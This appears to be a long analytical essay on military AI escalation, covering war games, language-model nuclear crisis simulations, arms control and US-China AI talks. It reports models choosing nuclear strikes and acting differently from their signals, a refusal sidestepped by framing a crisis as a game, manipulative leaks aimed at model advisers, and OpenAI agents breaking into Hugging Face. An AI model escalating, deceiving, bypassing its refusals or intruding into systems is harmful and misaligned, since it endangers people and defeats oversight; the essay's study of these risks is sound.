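China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States hacked a Chinese aircraft carrier to cut it off from China's central AI adviser. This had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the adviser. The United States and Japan then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode, and China only watched.

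China next took its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point of the blockade, and it failed. China turned to submarine warfare against shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When American and Japanese forces hunted the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The Americans and Japanese responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at the whole fleet around the islands and inflicted casualties. The fleet withdrew and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

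RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the war game, but the moves are clearer evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The American players couldn't interpret a blockade that a computer had suggested, and the Chinese side may have thought attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft carried little risk. Players also can't act at machine speed, so they have to imagine how it would affect them.

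Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve, as the Americans and Japanese did during their exercise. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate. A rival may pull back a drone to offer a truce or to get a better angle, and software may not be designed to recognize the offer.

The researchers concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can pause and losing machines provokes less anger than losing lives. They found it most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. In the game, the Americans and Japanese were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the more cautious side kept reacting to China's moves and eventually withdrew, so a government may abandon the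 safer arrangement under pressure.

A single game can't separate these effects from the choices of its particular players. The Chinese side had different aims from its opponents as well as different machines, and other players might have ignored the destroyer or refused to sink the submarine. RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends playing out more scenarios.

### Are people any calmer?

People also escalate crises, so a machine's behaviour has to be compared with theirs. In the crisis games behind CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most human participants felt "a natural pull to escalate" once a conflict threatened to become regional, even though they expected to gain little from it. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) found that people kept escalating in a simulated Taiwan crisis, while an AI playing the same role was more defensive. The Patriot crew that destroyed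 the Tornado and the crew of the *Vincennes* also thought they had to shoot before it was too late.

Machines don't fear for their lives, and they apply a rule the same way every time. A navy could program its drone boats never to fire first, even when a rival's radar is targeting them. It would be hard to give sailors that order and harder to be sure they would obey it. No one would fire if the rival was bluffing. If the rival did attack, the navy would lose a boat and have much better evidence of what the rival intends.

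A machine that feels no fear isn't necessarily cautious, though. Horowitz and Scharre note that AI programs have played strategy games with superhuman aggressiveness, and that AI pilots in simulated dogfights took risks that people would avoid. The designers of those programs wanted them to win. A rule against firing first also depends on the boat correctly recognising the first shot, which an enemy might fake. The rule would still stop loops in which each boat only reacts to the other's movements and radar, so it is probably worth having wherever the owner can accept losing the boat.

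Governments may also decline to use autonomous weapons in the most delicate situations. Harvard's Belfer Center expects American policymakers to limit them if China blockades Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and the difficulty of understanding advanced AI. Because a blockade unfolds slowly, restraint would put the Americans at relatively little disadvantage, but it would be much harder to sustain during an invasion. The balance of AI capability between rivals may also matter less than many people fear. In the randomised crisis games of 2023 described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, differing levels of AI capability had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

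The strongest evidence that machines calm conflicts comes from Lin-Greenberg's drone war games, which found that people react less angrily to losing a drone than a crewed aircraft. But rivals may also shoot at drones more often. Suppose one downed drone in 50 leads to a military strike, compared with one downed crewed aircraft in five. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones then makes strikes more likely only if rivals shoot down more than ten times as many.

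## What do AI models do when they are given the decisions in a simulated crisis?

The drone boats near the disputed island would follow rules that engineers wrote beforehand. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such rules. An officer can describe a crisis to it in ordinary words and ask what to do, but nobody can look up its answer in advance. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that American national security agencies have begun to use these models, and that developers are building versions to help senior officials plan for crises.

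Researchers test the models by having them play governments. They describe a country and a crisis to the model and have it choose from a list of actions. A program works out the consequences, and the model chooses again. The researchers score each action to compare how far different models escalate.

### Eight nations and one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of eight fictional nations, named after colours and modelled on real countries. In each game, one language model made the decisions for all eight. The games began with either a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack, and lasted 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could message the others and take up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Peaceful actions scored as low as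 −2 for escalation and a nuclear attack scored 60, so offsetting one nuclear attack took thirty actions at −2.

All five models escalated to some extent, usually even from the calm start. The nations tended to arm against each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Escalation came in jumps that were hard to predict. A raw version of GPT-4 escalated most, and it was the only one of the five that its developer had not trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues also had no human players for comparison.

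*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in the same war game, a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the differences depended on which model was playing. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision. The written discussions contained little real interaction, and changing the imaginary players' backgrounds did not have the effects that real backgrounds have on people.

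Other researchers have cited this study as evidence that models are more aggressive than experts, a stronger claim than the one in its own summary. The finding about backgrounds is probably more important. An essay on the defence website War on the Rocks points out that war game data reflect what the players learned in their careers and how much risk they tolerate. A model that can't reproduce the effects of those influences is a poor substitute for expert players, even if it picks the same action half the time.

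### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In February 2026 Payne published a study of three much newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One side had more nuclear weapons and the other had stronger conventional forces. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

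On each turn, both models wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of the other side's next move. Each then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn was over. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, and the models saw descriptions of them but no numbers. If a side chose anything on the nuclear part of the ladder, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing that choice with one up to three rungs higher. Only the side affected knew that this was an accident.

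| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached the rung for a limited nuclear strike, or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the rung for threatening cities, or higher | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Chose all-out nuclear war | Never | Never | Once |
| Action roughly matched signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |

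The wins exclude games in which a model played against itself. The percentages for the nuclear rungs include those games, as well as moves that accidents pushed to a higher rung.

Claude's signals were mostly accurate when little was at stake, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, 70 percent of the time it went further than it had announced. It often threatened cities but never attacked them. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models, despite holding more of the nuclear power. Under a deadline, it reached the rung for a limited nuclear strike every time. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another.

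That conclusion is sensible, but the deadline may not be the cause. The games with deadlines also had different stories from the games without them, including an imminent enemy first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Threats seldom made opponents back down. After a side made a move on the nuclear part of the escalation ladder, its opponent de-escalated about a quarter of the time. For moves at or above a limited nuclear strike, Payne gives the de-escalation rate as 18 percent in one place and 14 percent in another.

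### What 95 percent means

The study attracted wide attention for its finding that 95 percent of the games involved nuclear weapons. Payne told Axios, "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), used the figure for two findings. In 95 percent of games both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, and in 95 percent at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as using a nuclear weapon.

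The second figure is probably higher than the share of games with an actual strike, because it includes everything at or above the rung for a limited strike, and two of the higher rungs are only threats. Payne mentions three times when a side threatened cities before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon.

The accidents distort the results too. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on an internet forum, notes that they happened 46 times, always made matters worse and still counted in the models' totals. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, two of them because of accidents. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning. In the other, it had signalled a series of battlefield strikes and chosen the same, but the program turned them into an attack on cities. Payne treats that game as an example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint,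 and some of his paper's footnotes describe all-out war as the model's choice.

The rules also rewarded aggression. Each turn, the side with the more aggressive action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A threat against cities earned much less territory if neither side had yet used a nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one. The story about an enemy first strike included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Under these conditions, it is not very surprising that no model made a concession. The study is evidence that safety training didn't stop the models from playing such a game to win, but it is weaker evidence that they would recommend nuclear strikes to a real government.

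### Schelling and Kahn, as the models replay them

Payne thinks the games support ideas from both Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn. In their written reasoning, the models often discussed credibility and reputation, and Gemini described its own unpredictability as a deliberate tool, much as Schelling said a leader might use it. The side more willing to escalate usually gained, as Kahn would have expected. GPT-5.2's larger nuclear arsenal did not help when its opponents expected it to hold back.

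Other results fit less well with the theory that credible threats make both sides careful. Opponents usually rated Claude credible, but when it played itself, one side used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2, with a similar rating, played itself for 40 turns without either side using them. Credibility seems to have mattered less than what each model was credibly prepared to do, though this is only one game each. Payne also found that the models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct step but took it readily, and treated destroying cities as the real limit. Human leaders have not used nuclear weapons at all since 1945.

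These simulations are weak evidence of how governments would act. The models' training text must include a good deal of Cold War strategy, so a model that writes like Schelling may be repeating him. Payne suggests that the models may have crossed the lower line so easily partly because this literature often treats battlefield nuclear weapons as usable, and partly because the models feel no fear.

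### Restraint in other tests

Other recent experiments found much less nuclear use. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a bitter border dispute. The states held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. This surprised League and Dawson, who expected escalation based on the earlier studies, so they raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons. Their reaction is understandable, but if researchers keep adjusting games until something dramatic happens, the published results will exaggerate how often models escalate.

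The largest test so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also works on military decision systems. They wrote 151 scenarios and put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In about half the scenarios, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state in a crisis and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The researchers collected no answers from people, so nobody knows whether these rates are high.

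The models' answers were also unstable, with a model giving the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some attempts and something milder in others. The most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent. Across all the models, 31 percent of answers were nuclear when the state was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear policies.

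### Changing the answer by changing the words

Small changes to a model's settings or instructions can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking it to write about ways of de-escalating before it acted cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

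That conclusion goes too far. They tested only one model, with ten games for each change, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their own goals, so a nation that conceded everything would have looked like a success. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model that much less aggressive, an official who wants a tougher answer can probably get one just as easily.

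Even the language of the game can affect whether a model launches nuclear weapons. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game, where launching always won because the opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. When its side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English games and in none of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate dropped from 53 percent in English to 13 percent in Japanese, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese.

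Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. The original launch rate was 40 percent, so telling the model to reason in English, which it was already doing, more than doubled it. When reasoning in Japanese, the model often mentioned the moral cost or the millions of lives, although the prompt did not. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but can't check the models' training data. Five other models launched in most games regardless of language.

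### One model, three verdicts

GPT-5.2 was tested in three of these studies. It was almost passive in Payne's games without a deadline, chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and launched in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's games. Since the model was the same, the difference must come largely from the tests. Touchent told it that its leaders expected it to win, and launching carried no risk. Jensen and colleagues gave it an ambiguous crisis and milder options.

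A fixed list of options can also hide what a model would otherwise recommend. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their crisis questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time, mostly to propose combinations such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control questions, they chose it 14 times out of 24, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. A real adviser would spend much of its time on proposals like these, which most of the experiments leave out.

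A model may also behave differently if it thinks the crisis is a game. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Touchent presented the crisis as an academic board game, because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but would play the game. A launch by Claude in that game therefore shows very little about what it would do if it believed the question was real. But it shows that an official could get around the refusal by calling a real crisis an exercise.

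The systems that armed forces use may also behave differently, because they come with their own instructions, secret documents and connections to other software. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each one separately. If suppliers respond to the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted models by training theirs to refuse less, the military versions may be less cautious than tests of the public versions suggest. None of these studies tested newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

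### The person who reads the advice

None of these experiments had a person make the decisions with a model's advice, so they can't show what a minister would do with that advice. Rivera and colleagues worry that officials with too much information to absorb will come to follow a model's suggestions with little thought, which would in effect let it decide. They note that researchers have seen this over-reliance in other fields, but offer no evidence from international crises.

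The closest military evidence involves other kinds of software. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, the Israeli officers reviewing Lavender's names and the Chinese team in RAND's war game could all have rejected their computers' output, but they were short of time or other information, as leaders in a crisis usually are.

An AI adviser can influence a decision by choosing which options the minister sees, even if she doesn't follow its recommendation. Suppose she asks a model for three ways to respond to the sinking of a patrol boat, and it offers a naval exercise, a missile strike on one base and a wider bombing campaign. She may think the strike on one base is the moderate choice. If the model behaves as the models did in Payne's games, the list won't include a concession, and she may not notice the omission.

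When a model can answer the same question differently, an official who has already made a decision can keep asking until one answer supports it. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An official who asks once will probably get a milder answer, but one who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting the threat at least once, and can show the minister only that answer. If staff had to report every answer, the minister would see that the model usually recommended something else.

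### Advice, planning and execution

The case against letting a model carry out its own decisions in a crisis is strong. A model with a 1.9 percent chance of choosing nuclear use in each decision would have a 62 percent chance of choosing it at least once in 50 independent decisions. Most decisions in a crisis wouldn't be that dangerous, and a government could leave the model unconnected to any weapon. But the risk also accumulates for lesser actions that a rival might answer with force, such as switching on a targeting radar. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having said that people will stay in control of nuclear use, but Schwartz and Horowitz say Russia has made no such public commitment.

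Planning is harder to judge. A model that turns a minister's decision into orders for ships and aircraft doesn't choose whether to act, but it may choose routes, timing and targets, any of which could provoke the rival. A planner's mistakes are also harder to notice than an adviser's, because people rarely read every line of a long order. People would need to check at least the parts that a rival could see, such as how close the ships will come to its coast, and the model should not be able to send the orders itself.

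Adviser is the easiest role to defend giving a model, and models could be useful in it. An official could ask for the strongest argument against the option she prefers, or for reasons why a rival's move might be defensive. She would learn more by writing down her own view first, then putting the question to several models in different words, with and without a deadline. If the answers changed, she would know that they depended partly on how the question was worded.

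The minister's enemies could exploit the wording too. A rival that knew how strongly a model reacted to deadlines could leak a false report that its forces would move on Friday, and the report might end up among the documents the model reads. Unlike a prompt injection, the leak wouldn't need to contain any instructions. People also become reckless when they think time is running out, but a rival can't test different versions of the report on the minister first. If her staff use a commercial model, the rival can buy access to the same model, test a hundred versions and leak the one that works best.

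## Can rivals agree to limits, and could they check them?

Governments could reduce several of these dangers by agreeing on limits, such as barring AI from ordering a nuclear launch or keeping armed drone boats away from a disputed island. But each side would want to know that the other was complying, and autonomy is much harder to check than most things governments have agreed to limit.

### What an inspector could see

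New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Each country's inspectors could visit the other's bases, choose a missile and get a clear count of the warheads on it. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a check developed for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. There is nothing comparable to measure in AI. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence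 that all experts would accept.

Governments can also undo limits on autonomy quickly. Arms control specialists call the time a cheater would need to undo its compliance "breakout time." Replacing 100 scrapped missiles takes years, but a government that has switched off automatic mode on 100 drones can switch it back on before inspectors arrive. Limits are therefore more likely to work if they cover something visible that takes time to reverse.

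Limits on where weapons are deployed are good candidates for an agreement that rivals could check. Suppose two navies agree to keep armed drone boats at least 20 nautical miles from an island. Radar and satellites can detect a breach whatever the boats' settings, and a boat travelling at 20 knots would need an hour to reach the shore from that distance.

A drone's communications give only partial evidence of whether a person approves its strikes. If a person approves each one, the drone must exchange signals with its operator, and a rival can often detect radio signals it can't read. A drone that attacks in radio silence is probably doing so without a person's approval, unless its operator controls it through a fibre-optic cable. But radio traffic doesn't prove that a person is approving strikes, because a government could keep transmitting while software made the decisions.

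Records could help after an incident. Each day a navy could give its rival a "hash" of its drones' control log, a short code that is calculated from the log and would change if anyone altered a single entry. The rival couldn't learn from the code how the operators work. If a drone later sank a patrol boat, the navy could hand over that day's log, and the rival could confirm that nobody had altered it since the hash was made. The rival still couldn't be sure that the log was accurate when the hash was made. Test records have a similar weakness, since the software version that passed the tests may not be the one on the drone.

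Large data centres are the easiest to see. Those used to train the most capable models can use as much power as a city, and satellites can photograph their buildings, substations and cooling equipment. This is why MIRI would rather limit chips than AI research. But limits on data centres would do little about weapons already in service, because the software that steers a drone runs on a cheap chip inside it.

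### Leaders' promises

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing and set up no way to check compliance. The promise is also so narrow that the Soviet Perimeter system might have complied with it, because an officer made the final decision. It doesn't cover software that judges whether a missile warning is real, although a false warning nearly led to disaster in 1983. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* noted in May 2026 that little further cooperation had followed.

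The promise may hold anyway, because neither government has much reason to break it unless it begins to fear a disarming first strike.

The Trump administration has claimed a much broader agreement. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

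Under the first version, a ship's gun in automatic mode might break the agreement every time it fired. Under the second, an officer could launch a thousand drones that chose their own targets without breaking it. The second version also wouldn't cover two drone boats provoking each other near an island until the fighting became "major". Neither government seems to have published an agreed text. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, and the Americans had not yet released theirs.

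The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more detailed but is not binding. States that endorse it say they will test military AI, train the people who use it, have senior officials review the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early draft also called for human control of nuclear weapons, but the final text dropped that point. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia, whose practices worry Washington most, had not. The declaration may still help American allies adopt similar practices.

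### Two more years in Geneva

The United Nations talks could eventually produce binding law. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report published by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding.

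The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on one, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, and 163 states had backed one in committee the month before, but its resolutions aren't binding.

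The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible agreement but had not settled its legal status, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The coalition Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down".

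The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Countries did this with landmines in 1997, after the same convention failed to produce a ban. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 five members that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, decided to leave because they wanted mines for their defence. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could face the same pressure, especially if those weapons proved more useful than mines.

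In a 1995 protocol, the convention banned lasers designed to blind people, which few armies wanted, before anyone had used them widely. The convention's members could probably agree just as easily to ban a weapon that nobody can stop once it has started, but a ban based on China's 2018 definition would allow almost everything else.

A treaty also has to describe weapons that don't exist yet. CNAS notes that rules written around 1900 often fitted badly with the weapons armies later built. In 1899, several powers renounced shells whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas. In 1915, Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and could argue that it had fired no such shell. A ban on weapons that "select" their own targets might have a similar gap if software ranked the targets and a tired officer approved the whole list.

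### Preventing accidents without a treaty

Rivals can also agree on confidence-building measures, which make accidents less likely without limiting their weapons. These usually involve notifying the other side, sharing information or following common rules of behaviour. They can work between governments that distrust each other because both would lose from an accidental war.

The best model is probably the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. In May 1967, Soviet destroyers collided with the American destroyer USS *Walker* on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to stay well clear of each other, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit either side's fleet, and each captain could see for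 himself whether the other was following the rules.

A version for drones could set minimum distances, forbid them to switch on targeting radars near crewed ships, and name an officer to call when a drone goes astray. These rules would prevent some of the actions that keep automated boats reacting to each other in a loop. But a drone would still have to recognise which ships have crews.

Marking uncrewed craft would help with that. A light or radio code could show that nobody is on board, so that the other side's sailors and software would treat the craft differently. A navy is unlikely to put the marking on a crewed ship, because that would endanger its own sailors. It would be more tempted to leave a drone unmarked, because people hesitate to shoot at a ship that might have a crew.

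Agreed keep-out zones do more, because drones that never meet can't provoke each other, but they are harder to negotiate. A 20-mile zone around an island favours whichever side has missiles on the nearby coast, and a government that claims the island may think accepting the zone weakens its claim.

A hotline lets leaders explain an event while it is still going on. Washington and Moscow set theirs up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the USS *Liberty* in June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading there to help the ship. The Soviets could follow the aircraft and see that this was true, but a denial over the same line in 1983 would have given them nothing to check.

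Direct calls between rivals also help only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open government talks on AI. In September, in Washington, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry had confirmed both measures.

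The Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House had given no date for opening the channel, and that the two governments had not said which incidents it would cover or what they would tell each other.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also interviewed, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report incidents.

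His last point may matter most. OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and a government can't warn a rival about an incident it doesn't know about. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have found them first and assumed Washington had sent them. If a company raises an alert within an hour, its government has a chance to use the channel in time.

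Each side also has reasons to say little. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials told Chow (2026) that the talks would give Washington insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the Americans. A report explaining exactly how an agent escaped would help the other side prevent a similar accident, but might also show them how to break in.

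In November Bessent said work on the dialogue had begun. In a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether technical staff have met. The Shenzhen summit took place days after Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by VOA, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

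### Promises between companies

AI developers have made promises to each other as well. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of development, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged to match that commitment. Employees of AI companies have signed their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, but they can't commit their employers to anything.

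The matched pledge covers the least demanding of Amodei's proposals, and it could make the others possible. Competitors can't see each other's unreleased models, but an evaluator working inside a company can see that company's. How much this reassures competitors depends on what the evaluators may look at and whether they may tell anyone. An evaluator who reports only to the company's management would do little to reassure them.

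Coordinating the pace is harder, partly because American competition law generally forbids rival companies to agree to hold back their products. An open agreement to slow down would therefore probably need the government's approval. Each company can still slow down alone and invite others to follow, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

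On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord covers more companies than the exchange between Amodei and Altman, including Meta, but it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but those controls don't have to include a limit on how fast it develops AI.

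### Would restraint last?

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies to reduce tension without first trusting each other. One side announces a series of small concessions, carries them out on schedule and invites the other to respond in kind. Each step is too small to endanger the side taking it and easy for the other to see. If the other side makes concessions too, the steps get bigger. If it takes advantage, the first side responds firmly and then returns to the plan.

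President Kennedy did something like this in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. By August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The treaty needed no inspectors because fallout from these tests drifts across borders, where other countries can detect it. It left out underground tests, which are easier to hide, because the governments couldn't agree on inspections.

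In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush went further and announced he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from service. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The two sides did not agree to any inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to carry out some of its promises. Gorbachev also had his own reasons to collect these weapons, because the Soviet Union was falling apart. Both cases suggest that small steps work best when each side already wants to stop and needs some assurance that the other will too.

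Anthropic's commitment and OpenAI's response fit the first stage of Osgood's scheme. Whether a larger step could follow depends on what a cheater would gain, which a simple repeated game can illustrate. Suppose two developers each gain 3 a month if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single month, racing is better for each developer whatever the other does. But if they expect to compete for years, and each will race permanently once it catches the other cheating, a cheater gives up later gains. If each values a gain next month at 90 percent of the same gain this month, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least seven months.

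The limit is much tighter if they expect the contest to end soon. If each values next month's gains at only 70 percent of this month's, cheating pays if it can stay hidden for two months. This leads to the sceptics' best argument against a pact on superintelligence, which is that if the first to succeed could dominate everyone else, there might be no later chance to punish it. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections either, and secretly expanded its weapons programme.

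Mistaken accusations can also end a pact. If monitoring has a 5 percent chance each month of wrongly reporting cheating, a pact between two developers who never forgive has a 46 percent chance of ending within a year, even if neither cheats. If they retaliate only after two bad reports in a row, the chance is under 3 percent. Waiting for a second report gives a real cheater an extra month, which the developers can tolerate in the patient case but not in the hurried one.

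Sceptics also question whether rivals would accept a limit. A cap at today's level preserves the leader's advantage, so the side that is behind has reason to refuse or cheat. The leader has little reason to accept a pause that lets its rival catch up. McGuire thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes talks harder. A 1922 naval treaty faced the same problem because it allowed Japan only three battleships for every five American ones. Everyone could count the ships, and Japan kept to the ratio for more than a decade. But in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave because it no longer accepted being the weaker power.

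The sceptics are probably right about a general limit on AI capability, because a rival could cheat in secret and the cheating might decide the contest. Their argument is much weaker against rules for drones at sea. A boat that enters a keep-out zone shows up on radar within minutes and gains its owner very little, and if the agreement fails, the other navy can send its own boats back in the same day.
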